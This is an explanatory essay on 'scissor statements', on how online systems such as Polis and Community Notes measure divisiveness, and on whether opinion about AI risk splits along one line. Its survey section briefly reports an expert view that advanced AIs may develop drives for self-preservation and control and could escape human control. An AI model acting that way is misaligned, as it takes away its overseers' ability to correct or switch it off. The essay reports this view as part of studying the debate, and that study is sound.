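# Scissor statements and AI risk: why people who disagree about the danger may be unable to agree on policy

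## What a scissor statement is

A scissor statement is a claim that seems plainly true to some members of a community and plainly false to others, and that sets them against each other once they discuss it. The term comes from "Sort by Controversial", a short story that Scott Alexander posted on the blog Slate Star Codex on 30 October 2018. Within three months, American political columnists were using it to describe real disputes. It now has an entry on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about the dangers of AI.

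People disagree very widely about those dangers. The concerned give a high probability to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or a comparably drastic and lasting loss, while the sceptics give it a low one. The two groups often also want different things from governments and AI companies. More discussion will make their dispute worse if it works like the one in Alexander's story. If it is an ordinary disagreement, evidence should narrow it, and it makes some sense to wait for that evidence or pay for more of it.

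### The story

Reddit lets users vote on posts and sort them by how controversial they are. In the story, a company uses that feature to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict controversy, because controversy sells. In the version that Alexander (2021) authorised for audio, the boss, Brad, gives the project to a new programmer named Shiri, then sends the narrator to help when she can't get the network to work. Shiri has run it on an archive of 1.7 billion comments, and it has produced hypothetical scenarios about American politics that sound suitably controversial. The programmers then try it on themselves, which the narrator contrasts with states that tested weapons and diseases on prisoners and minorities, supposing that the programmers were either nicer or dumber than those people.

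This time the program produces a statement about the design of the company's own software. Boing Boing, a culture and technology website, reprinted the scene that follows. The narrator finds the statement obviously false and assumes that Shiri, who thinks it is true and whose English is not very good, must have misread it. She takes offence when the narrator explains what "true" and "false" mean. The narrator thinks the statement describes a plan to combine every bad design technique in a way that nobody could ever repair. Shiri thinks it describes the right way to build the code, and that the company is more or less doing this already, so moving away from it would take a complete rewrite.

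They go next door to ask two senior coders, Blake and David. Blake immediately sides with the narrator and asks why anyone is bothering him with such garbage. David sides with Shiri. He is a native English speaker, which should rule out a language problem, but the narrator still suspects a misunderstanding. David feels more and more talked down to and decides that Blake and the narrator are bad programmers. The four of them take the dispute to Brad.

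The quarrel leads to a firing. The narrator also realizes that the political scenarios match real American fights, such as the one over Colin Kaepernick, the football player who knelt during the national anthem in protest, and suspects that somebody is releasing these statements on purpose. The narrator responds by withdrawing from society and getting a gun. On the forum MetaFilter, several readers in a thread also titled *Sort By Controversial* (2019) disliked nearly all of this, including the treatment of Shiri's English. Columnists responded more favorably. In *Four Lessons From the Covington Kids Kerfuffle*, an article for the American political site The Bulwark, Sykes (2019) saw scissor statements already at work in the disputes over Kaepernick, the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh, campus rape and wedding cakes for gay couples.

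### Four marks

The story supplies four marks by which to recognise a scissor statement, and a real dispute may show some of them without the others.

1. **The claim seems obvious to each side, in opposite directions.** Nobody in the office finds the design question difficult. Sykes describes the feeling as "total incredulity that somebody could possibly disagree".
2. **The claim looks harmless until people discuss it.** A reader who meets it on a list sees a triviality. In the narrator's words, it "doesn't activate until you start discussing it with somebody".
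3. **Each side concludes that the other is confused or malicious.** The opponent seems an imbecile to begin with, then a liar. Then the lies seem to hang together, since a person who is determined to stay wrong about one thing has to bend everything else to fit. By the end the opponent seems bent on making everybody hate you, so that nobody will listen to your argument. (Anna Salamon, in *Scissors Statements for President?*, traces this to a blind spot on each side.)
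4. **Knowing about the effect gives no protection.** The narrator has heard people propose a firm rule against fighting over such statements, and asks how they know that they are not in the wrong. From the inside, the fight looks like the one issue that really is worth a fight.

The story's horror depends on that last mark, but a real case doesn't support it well. In January 2019, short videos spread online of students from Covington, Kentucky, in pro-Trump caps at the Lincoln Memorial in Washington. Some viewers saw brutish intolerance, while others saw brave young conservatives, and the columnist Ross Douthat compared the row to Alexander's scissor. Sykes, who endorsed the comparison, admitted to having sent an indignant tweet after the first videos. Yet within days Sykes was arguing that neither picture was likely to be true, and that the teenagers had behaved well at some moments and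 badly at others. Since at least one participant moved past an initial reaction, either Covington was a weak example of a scissor statement or people can recover from the effect of one.

LessWrong's *scissors statements* entry is looser than the four marks. It describes a sentence that someone has selected to cause incendiary disagreement, which works because many people disagree sharply about it and care a lot. The entry doesn't mention that the sentence looks harmless or that warnings about it are useless. A claim can also have all four marks without anyone having selected it for its effect.

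### What it is easy to confuse it with

An ambiguous sentence can also make people disagree. One person who hears "the chicken is ready to eat" thinks of dinner, and another thinks of a hungry bird. They can resolve the disagreement by asking which meaning was intended. The narrator tries to resolve the disagreement with Shiri in the same way, but fails.

A scissor statement would divide people even in the most neutral wording anyone could find. This distinguishes it from an insult, which offends because of its wording. If someone told a meeting that only an idiot would cycle to work, the cyclists would take offence. Saying that cycling in this town is riskier than driving would avoid most of that offence, though people could still dispute the factual claim.

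Wedge issues are closer to scissor statements and harder to tell apart from them. A campaign picks a wedge issue to split the other party's supporters. It might, for instance, back a ballot measure on gun control to set a rival's rural voters against its urban ones. The strategists already know about the division, and most of the voters know which side they are on before the campaign raises the issue. Alexander's programmers, by contrast, had no idea that they differed. One commenter in MetaFilter's *Sort By Controversial* thread thought "wedge issue" was a good enough name for the whole idea. Another held that a real scissor statement would have to be a political equivalent of the famous photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold, and would have to cut across existing ideologies. This commenter could hardly imagine such a statement. The office quarrel meets that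 standard, but Kaepernick's protest does not, because it split Americans largely along existing lines.

Other questions are merely hard, such as whether house prices in Leeds will be higher in three years than they are now. People give different answers, but they hold them loosely and can see how a sensible person might disagree. Nobody finds the answer obvious, so the question lacks the first mark of a scissor statement, and the other marks depend on that one.

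### Fiction, and a version that can be tested

All of this comes from a fictional story about a fictional program. Nobody has demonstrated the strong version of the idea, in which a machine can write a sentence that splits any chosen community, wrecks relations among the people who discuss it, and works even on those who know what it is. At least one blogger, in *Real Life Sort by Controversial*, has asked ChatGPT to write scissor statements, however.

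Some of the objections in MetaFilter's *Sort By Controversial* thread apply beyond the story itself. One reader thought that Alexander had cause and effect backwards, since people already disagreed and Kaepernick's kneeling gave them an occasion to fall out. Another pointed out that a program trained on past controversies will naturally produce things that look like past controversies. A third observed that in 1863 the statement "black people should be enslaved" would have fitted the story's description, and that the trouble then was a conflict of values, which clearer thinking about propositions would not have removed. Another reader recognised the whole escalation, up to the attempts to destroy the other person, from what happened after pointing out sexism and racism at work. These last two cases show that a claim can fit the description of a scissor statement without both sides being under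 an illusion, because one side may be right and may have good reason to be angry.

Research on controversy also gives little support to the idea that a sentence can divide people by its own power. *ControversialQA* (2023), a study of whether programs can identify controversial answers to questions, describes an answer about gift cards that its model misjudged. Some people like the freedom gift cards give and others resent having to spend the money in a shop they dislike, but a reader would have to know this from experience because the text does not show it. What provokes controversy also varies between communities. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) compared the wording of controversial and uncontroversial posts in several online communities. The word "crossfit" was associated with controversy in a fitness forum, and the phrase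 "cheated on my" in a relationships forum, but some phrases associated with controversy in one community were not in another. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017) defines a measure called contention, which is roughly the proportion of people in a given population who disagree on a topic. By that measure, climate change is contentious among the American public but not among scientists. So it makes little sense to call a claim a scissor statement without naming the community it divides.

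A weaker claim remains, and researchers can test it. In a given community, some statements split people into two confident groups far more than most statements do, and discussing them makes the groups surer of themselves or more hostile than before. To check for the split, researchers would need to ask people how sure they are as well as whether they agree, and see whether the answers cluster at confident agreement and confident disagreement. To measure the effect of discussion, they would need to record what people believe and what they think of the other side before and after they argue, and compare the changes with those in a group that argues about a dull topic. If the answers cluster in the middle, or if discussion brings the two groups closer together, the statement is not a scissor for that community.

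The same experiment could show whether knowing about scissor statements protects people, if the researchers warned half of the participants beforehand. A reader in the *Sort By Controversial* thread wondered whether the person releasing statements in the story might intend them as an inoculation. Mild exposure would plausibly help. Alexander's narrator would disagree, but there is no data to support either view.

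### Probabilities and releases

Expressing beliefs as numbers makes it easier to tell whether two people's beliefs are getting closer. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A prior is a person's credence before seeing a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Maria comes home and wonders whether her flatmate is in. At this hour the flatmate is in about one evening out of five, so Maria's prior is 20%. Then she notices a light under the flatmate's door. When the flatmate is in, the light is on 90% of the time. When the flatmate is out it is still on 30% of the time, because the flatmate often forgets the switch. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 divided by 30, which is 3. To update, Maria turns her prior into odds, 20 to 80 or 1 to 4, and multiplies:

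odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 equal a credence of 3/7, or about 43%. The light has more than doubled Maria's credence, but she still thinks the flatmate is probably out.

In these terms, a claim seems obviously true to someone whose credence in it is near 100%, and obviously false to someone whose credence is near 0%. Two people can end up that far apart because they started from different priors or because they disagree about the likelihood ratio. For example, a third flatmate who is certain that the absent one never leaves a light on would take the same strip of light as close to proof.

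Much of the argument about AI models is over how developers should release them. An open-weight release publishes a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or alter the model. The developer cannot undo such a release. A restricted release makes the model available only to selected users, or only with safeguards.

The claim "this model is too dangerous to release" could be a scissor statement, or it could be the subject of an ordinary dispute that evidence can settle. It sounds like a technical judgement, yet one person may find it obviously true of a given model and another obviously false. Their argument could easily shift from the model to each other's motives, with one side accused of scaremongering and the other of recklessness. But the claim is also in large part a prediction. Developers can test a model before they release it, and after release people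 either do the feared harm with it or they do not.

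## How divisive statements are found and measured

Reddit's "controversial" score, from which the program in Alexander's story learned, uses nothing but the number of votes up and the number of votes down. The formula, which jan-krueger (2017), in *Reddit's Score*, wrote out in Java, is:

score = (ups + downs) ^ (smaller count / larger count)

The sum is the number of people who voted. The exponent is 1 when they split evenly and falls towards 0 as the split becomes more uneven. With 100 votes up and 100 down, the score is 200 to the power of 1, or 200. With 150 up and 50 down, the sum is still 200, but the exponent is 1/3 and the score is about 5.8. If either count is zero, the score is zero. A commenter in *getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a thread that applied the formula to posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this rule to Reddit's code.

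A post with many votes can outscore a more evenly split post with fewer votes. A post with 10,000 votes up and 5,000 down scores about 122, even though two thirds of its voters liked it, while a post with 50 up and 50 down scores only 100.

A worse problem is that totals don't show who voted which way. Imagine a town meeting of 50 drivers and 50 cyclists. Statement A gets 25 votes from drivers and 25 from cyclists. Statement B gets 48 from drivers and 2 from cyclists. Both have 50 votes for and 50 against, so both score 100, but only B sets drivers against cyclists. Statement A might divide people within each group, or it might be so dull that people voted more or less at random.

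### Gaps between groups

The obvious fix is to subtract one group's support from the other's. Statement A has 50% support in both groups, so its gap is zero, while Statement B has 96% support among the drivers and 4% among the cyclists, a gap of 92 points.

Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding political divisiveness using online participation data*, measured real proposals this way. Shortly before the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil, they opened websites where volunteers could build a government program from the candidates' proposals (120 in France and 67 in Brazil) without seeing who had made each one. Fewer than 2,000 French participants supplied over a million preferences between proposals, and nearly 750 Brazilians supplied 150,000. They scored each proposal by its win percentage, which is how often people who saw it chose it over the alternatives.

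A French proposal to leave the Schengen agreements and restore border controls won 65.2% of the time among participants on the right and 26.9% among those on the left, a gap of 38.3 points. A Brazilian proposal to expand privatisation had a gap of 62.9 points. The gaps by sex, age, education and place were smaller than those by politics, although equal pay for women and men ranked second among Brazilian women's priorities and 22nd among men's. Navarrete and colleagues acknowledge that the participants leaned left, were highly educated and were mostly men, so the gaps can't be assumed to hold for French or Brazilian voters in general.

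To compute a gap, someone has to choose the groups in advance. That works for parties, but in Alexander's office nobody could have named the two groups before the argument started. Navarrete and colleagues therefore devised a second measure that needs no information about the participants. Take one proposal, say a new constitution. For each rival proposal, split the participants into those who preferred the new constitution and those who preferred the rival. Work out the new constitution's win percentage in each half, and take the difference, ignoring its sign. The divisiveness of the new constitution is the average of these differences over all the rivals:

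D(i) = average over every rival j of | score of i among those who chose i over j − score of i among those who chose j over i |

By this measure, the most divisive French proposal was a constituent assembly to found a Sixth Republic, at 53.6 points, followed by a promise not to send French soldiers to Ukraine, at 53.2. The assembly was the 11th most popular proposal and the promise about soldiers the 89th, so ranking proposals by popularity would not have shown that both were highly divisive. Popularity accounted for less than 3% of the variation in divisiveness in France and about 12% in Brazil. The paper calls popularity and divisiveness uncorrelated, which slightly overstates the case for Brazil, where the correlation was weak but statistically significant.

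Divisiveness is also harder to measure than popularity. About 40,000 French preferences were enough to get close to the final popularity ranking, but the divisiveness ranking needed about 300,000 for the same accuracy. The researchers also removed proposals one at a time and counted how often the others moved by more than four places. By this test, the French popularity ranking was 87.7% robust and the divisiveness ranking only 33.9%. A ranking of divisive statements from a small survey is therefore probably very unreliable.

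The second measure separates strong feeling from indifference, which Reddit's totals can't do, but it doesn't show whether the people who agree about one proposal also agree about others. Suppose that Statement A's 50 supporters, half of them drivers and half cyclists, would always choose it over anything else, and that its opponents never would. Its divisiveness would be as high as possible, even though it doesn't set drivers against cyclists.

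### Groups drawn from the votes

Polis is an online consultation tool that looks for groups of people who consistently vote alike. A convener poses a broad question, participants submit short statements, and everyone votes to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain what the software does with the votes.

1. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Many people never see some of the statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops people who have voted fewer than seven times.
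2. It squeezes the table into a flat map by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the voters spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. People who vote alike land close together.
3. It sorts the people on the map into clusters. It tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated ones.
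4. For each statement and each cluster, it estimates the chance that a member agrees, as (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes).

Two useful figures follow from step 4. Representativeness is a cluster's estimated chance of agreeing divided by everyone else's. Group-aware consensus multiplies the chances for all the clusters together, so that a single hostile cluster pulls the figure down however large the majority is. If the software had found the drivers and the cyclists, it would rate the two statements like this:

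| Measure | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's score | 100 | 100 |
| Gap in support between the groups | 0 points | 92 points |
| Representativeness for the drivers | 1 | about 16 |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.25 | about 0.05 |

The best-known use of Polis is a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about Uber. After the organisers cleaned the data, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained, and the people fell into a pro-Uber and an anti-Uber cluster. Small and colleagues noticed that some topics divided the clusters under one framing and united them under another. For example, the anti-Uber cluster tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve. The clusters disagreed about whether Uber already faced enough regulation, yet both wanted fair rules and compulsory insurance. So a statement can divide people even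 if its topic doesn't. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* lists finding such common ground as one purpose of the clusters.

The number of opinion clusters Polis reports depends partly on how its software calculates them. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the software never chooses fewer than two clusters, so even a public that agreed on everything would be split into at least two groups. It reported exactly two in 74.6% of the conversations where the number was available. The software also starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the number depends partly on the order in which votes came in. When Gelauff recomputed the number of clusters from the final votes alone, 42 of 112 conversations gave a different number, usually a higher one. Gelauff argues that the reported numbers are not the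 single correct reading of the votes, but doesn't argue that the new ones are better.

The software also influences which statements people vote on. Since 2018, Polis has favoured statements that separate the clusters when it chooses what to show next, except during a period in 2025 and 2026 when a bug switched this off. It also favours new and popular statements.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) also criticises the mathematics, objecting that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data and that some people end up in a cluster whose centre is far from their own views. Even a correct count of clusters can mislead. In an example from *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022), 85% of people are in one cluster and the rest are scattered over many small ones, so the society looks fractured by the number of clusters even though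 most people agree.

### Positions on a line

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does without clusters. Users write notes that correct or explain a misleading post, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that decides which notes the public sees. Birdwatch was the system's original name. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

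rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater position × note position)

The general mean is the tendency of all raters to find notes helpful. The rater term, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls "Contributor Friendliness", accounts for some people being easier to please than others. The note term is the note's appeal to raters overall. The last term, a product, is positive when the rater and note values have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so it raises the note's rating in one camp and lowers it in the other.

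The model starts with no information about the raters, including who is on the left or the right. It adjusts all the terms and positions to bring its predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier on the terms than on the positions. The model therefore first uses people's positions to account for as much of the ratings as it can. A note can get a high note term only if raters in very different positions find it helpful.

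In the example of the drivers and cyclists, suppose 1 means approval and 0 means disapproval, the general mean is 0.5, and all the rater terms are zero. The drivers are at +1 and the cyclists at −1. Statement B then has a term of 0 and a position of 0.46, which gives predictions of 0.96 for the drivers and 0.04 for the cyclists. Statement A's term and position are both 0, which gives a prediction of 0.5 for everyone. A statement that nearly everybody likes has a term of about 0.45 and a position near 0.

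Community Notes labels a note helpful when its term is at least 0.40 and unhelpful when it is −0.08 or lower. Statements A and B would both fall between these thresholds and be labelled as needing more ratings, but their positions in the fitted model would distinguish them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) interprets the note term as helpfulness across viewpoints and the note position as the polarisation in its ratings. A scissor statement would have a term near zero and an extreme position. X uses the model to find notes with the opposite profile, but sorting the same output differently would give a list of candidate scissor statements.

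Survey evidence suggests that the positions reflect real differences in viewpoint. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues asked Twitter users to rate notes picked by this kind of model and notes picked by simpler methods, such as requiring a large majority of helpful ratings. Democrats found the model's picks about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten, although the model had no data on anyone's party. However, raters judge whether a note is helpful, and a person can find a note true but unhelpful, so a list of extreme notes isn't quite a list of claims that people believe or disbelieve.

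### Does the split run along a single line?

Most arguments about a divided community assume a single-line split, in which knowing a person's side on one question predicts their side on most related ones. If that is right, one number per person should account for much of the variation in people's answers.

The simplest test of whether a community divides along one line is the share of the variation in its answers that the main axis captures. In the Uber consultation in Taiwan, the main axis captured 22% and the next captured 6.2%. If the answers to the 98 statements had been unrelated, each axis would have captured about 1% on average. The participants therefore did divide mainly along one line, although it left most of the variation unexplained. The weaker axis seemed to follow attitudes to regulation, which were largely independent of attitudes to Uber.

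The share of the spread that each axis accounts for can mislead when a researcher fits several axes and compares them. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, giving every rater and note positions on two axes instead of one. The stronger axis accounted for 57.4% of the spread in the note positions and the weaker one for 42.6%. When they fitted the model to a randomly scrambled set of ratings, the two axes split the spread 50/50. Because an axis of pure noise can account for about half the spread, the 42.6% share alone is not evidence that the weaker axis matters.

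Their better test was to hide 2% of the ratings, fit the model to the rest, and measure its error on the hidden ones. On a snapshot of 55.7 million ratings, the typical error was 0.377 when the model gave nobody a position, 0.309 when it gave each person a position on one line, 0.290 with two lines, and 0.289 with three. The first line accounts for most of the improvement, the second for some, and the third for almost none. On scrambled ratings, adding positions gave no improvement.

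Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the main axis as left versus right and the additional axis as trust in institutions. They also tried to predict how people would rate notes about COVID using a model fitted without notes on that topic, and did the same for Ukraine. For both topics, people's positions on the additional axis improved the predictions more than their positions on the main one, though the researchers caution that what carried over may not be exactly trust in institutions.

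In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tested a second axis, found that it cut the error only from 0.076 to 0.073, and kept to one. That is an improvement of about 4%. The later study reached the opposite conclusion from a fairly similar improvement of 6%. Wojcik and colleagues had only a few thousand notes, so they had good reason to worry about fitting noise, but that worry mostly goes away with millions of notes. Whether a community counts as split along a single line therefore depends partly on how much data researchers have collected and how much error they will accept.

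People whose opinions differ along a single line may form two camps, or they may be spread gradually along it, with most of them somewhere in the middle. Andreou and Sirivianos checked whether positions formed two separate peaks, and found both patterns in the same community. Left-right positions formed two peaks among people who had rated at least 50 notes, while positions on institutional trust formed a smooth gradient however active the raters were.

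Answers can also line up when the underlying opinions do not. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research on legislatures by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, who showed that when parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party split even if members differ on several issues. The choice of questions matters too, since answers to ten questions about one narrow dispute will nearly always fall along a single line. Testing whether opinion on AI risk splits this way therefore requires questions about more than the size of the risk. Community Notes data can't settle that question. Of the ten topics in the data, only scams and cryptocurrency divided raters less along the left-right axis than AI and technology did, but the AI and technology notes correct social media posts and have little to do with forecasts of catastrophe.

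### Machines that predict or write such statements

All the measures described so far need votes. The program in the story could rate how divisive a statement would be before anyone had seen it, and some people have tried to get language models to do the same.

The blogger who asked a free version of ChatGPT for scissor statements got plenty of them with only a few prompts, but readers were unimpressed. One thought the results just took sides in well-known controversies in rather obnoxious language. Another pointed to insults such as "intellectually lazy" and argued that the provocation came from the wording, since the positions were ordinary. The blogger then spent an hour trying to sharpen a single statement and reported little improvement. One reader suspected that the model's training had made it tend toward generic statements.

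This attempt is weak evidence about what language models can do. One person spent an afternoon using a model that has since been far surpassed, and nobody put the statements to a vote. A fair test would mix machine-written statements with ordinary ones, have a community vote on all of them, and compare how sharply each statement divided the voters.

Researchers who build programs to detect polarising text can also confuse wording with position. *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting polarisation, defines polarisation by stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation and intolerance towards other groups. A program that applied this definition perfectly would catch many insults but miss the statement about software design that split Alexander's programmers, because nothing in that statement was hostile.

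Predicting how groups will respond to a statement is closer to what is needed. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) had several models predict how harmful men and women would find various claims, some of which the researchers had labelled divisive. Amazon's Titan model predicted an average rating of 1 for one sex and 6 for the other on the claim that all diseases can spread through radio waves, which was not expected to divide them. On several abortion claims labelled divisive, models predicted no difference. These are hand-picked failures of older models, so they show that such predictions need checking against real people, but not how often current models get them right.

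More of the recent work aims at agreement than at division. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to mediate between people with different opinions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes candidate group statements from the participants' opinions, and another model predicts how strongly people will endorse each one. The participants criticise a draft and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the 2023 study involved 5,734 UK residents, who tended to prefer the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at a little over 56%.

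Some objections concern what counts as success. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that the Habermas Machine uses a voting rule to choose among its candidate statements, and argues that the rule should guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation, so that they can at least avoid the statements they dislike most. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. The agreement may also be weaker than it sounds, because "common ground" here means propositions that people accept for the purposes of the conversation but need not deeply believe, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The same paper suggests that such systems could help clarify exactly where people differ before they vote or negotiate.

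*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that ambiguous statements were no better at uniting people than clear ones in four sets of Polis data, and in some of the data they did worse. The researchers used a language model to measure how ambiguous each statement was, and scored its ability to unite people by its support in whichever group liked it less. (Statement A would score 50% and Statement B 4%.) Although each side can read a vague proposal as it likes, the researchers suggest that it may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

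Evidence from simulated people is weaker. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), software agents stood in for Swiss lawmakers and wrote unifying statements for six parties on twelve popular votes. Despite a strict length limit, the statements generally covered more of a party's internal viewpoints than its own press releases did. But those viewpoints belonged to the simulated lawmakers, so the result doesn't show whether the real ones would have felt represented.

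The Habermas Machine's design could be used to find disagreement as well as agreement. Its two models, one that writes statements and one that predicts each person's endorsement, could search for the statement with the widest gap in endorsement between two groups. This would be fairly close to the program in Alexander's story, and it seems much more promising than asking a chatbot for controversial sentences. However, it would still optimise for a split in votes, whereas the story's statements had effects beyond that.

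### What a split in the votes leaves open

A scissor statement makes relations worse once people discuss it, and a tally of votes can't show whether that happened. Suppose 48 drivers and 2 cyclists agree with Statement B. Drivers and cyclists may have disagreed about it for years before anybody wrote it down. Or most of them may have had no view until someone raised it at a meeting, which ended in two hostile camps. The votes afterwards would be the same in either case. Polis has no reply threads, so it can find two opposed clusters even among people who have never talked to each other.

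Votes also don't record how sure people are, since someone who is 55% sure of a statement and someone who is 99% sure may both click "agree". Hesitation before voting might be a rough measure of doubt. Gelauff found that people took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed with it, after controlling for the statement's length and how controversial it was. The difference is small and could reflect discomfort as easily as doubt.

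The Habermas Machine study compared groups that had a mediator with groups that talked without one. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that views converged more in the mediated groups. So at least one kind of discussion brought people closer together, but it had a mediator built to find agreement, which few arguments have.

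## Whether opinion on AI risk divides along one line

People who argue about AI online tend to sort each other into "doomers" and "accelerationists", but published estimates of the danger only partly fit this division. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for the probability a person assigns to catastrophe, collects guesses that range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, is at about 50%, which doesn't fit either camp very well.

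A person's estimate of the danger from AI might seem to predict which policies they support. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has an obvious reason to want a pause in development, oppose open-weight releases and favour strict regulation, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary does not. If most people reason this way, opinion on AI risk divides along one line, and people who disagree about one model's release will usually disagree about the other policies too.

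### Two clusters of experts

The best evidence that opinion divides along one line comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale and said how soon the world should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

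Respondents' answers to different questions were correlated. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. People at the other end expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The views were also correlated with policy preferences. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4 out of 5, while those who would never build AGI gave it 1.8.

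The beliefs in each cluster are less closely related than the labels suggest. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

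The sample is also a problem. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The safety researchers were far more worried than the other respondents, and including a small group of like-minded people in a survey can make beliefs look more strongly correlated than they are among experts in general.

### The public and the parties

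Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the public's preferences on a much larger scale. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was stronger among those who thought AI risky, but didn't depend on whether people were on the left or the right.

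So a person's sense of the danger partly predicts their views on policy, but in some groups a preference for safety did not go with a preference for government control. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first, yet they were keener on government control. Brazilians preferred safety to innovation but slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. Another study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), found that views on regulation were more political among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity, which suggests that opinion may divide along one line more clearly among the worried than among the hopeful.

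In the United States, worries about AI cross party lines, as the Associated Press reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The poll behind that story found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

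The parties are further apart on some questions than on others. Useful comparisons come from a Pew survey of June 2025, described in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), and from a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* gives figures on regulation, The Greek Courier (2026) reports a poll on attitudes to AI in general, and *Trump and AI* (2026) is a poll of 1,007 likely voters. They found:

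| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew survey |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | The Greek Courier |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | The Brighter Side of News |
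| Approve of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

The polls used different samples and wordings, so a difference of a few points means little. But the parties barely differ on whether AI is risky, and they differ a lot on regulation and on the president. The third and last rows come from the same voters, who largely agreed on what to prioritise but disagreed sharply about how Trump was doing. That disagreement probably reflects their views of Trump more than their views of AI.

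Neither party has a settled lead on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported a poll from early March 2026 in which 20% of voters thought Republicans were better on the issue, 19% preferred Democrats, and 33% thought both were inadequate. In September, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican lead, and a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic one. Partisan views of the government can also reverse. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. With a Republican in the White House, this may be mostly a judgement about who would do the regulating.

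Even fear of extinction is a poor guide to what American voters want. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, so most voters who named AI as a top issue did not think extinction likely.

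### More than two camps

Arguments among researchers often divide along a different line. On one side are people who work on AI "ethics", meaning present harms such as biased decisions and mistreated workers. On the other are people who work on "safety" or "alignment", meaning mainly the risk that powerful AI escapes human control. The two groups clashed in March 2023 over an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but critics who also worked on the harms of AI objected that it dwelt on speculative risks while companies were already hurting people.

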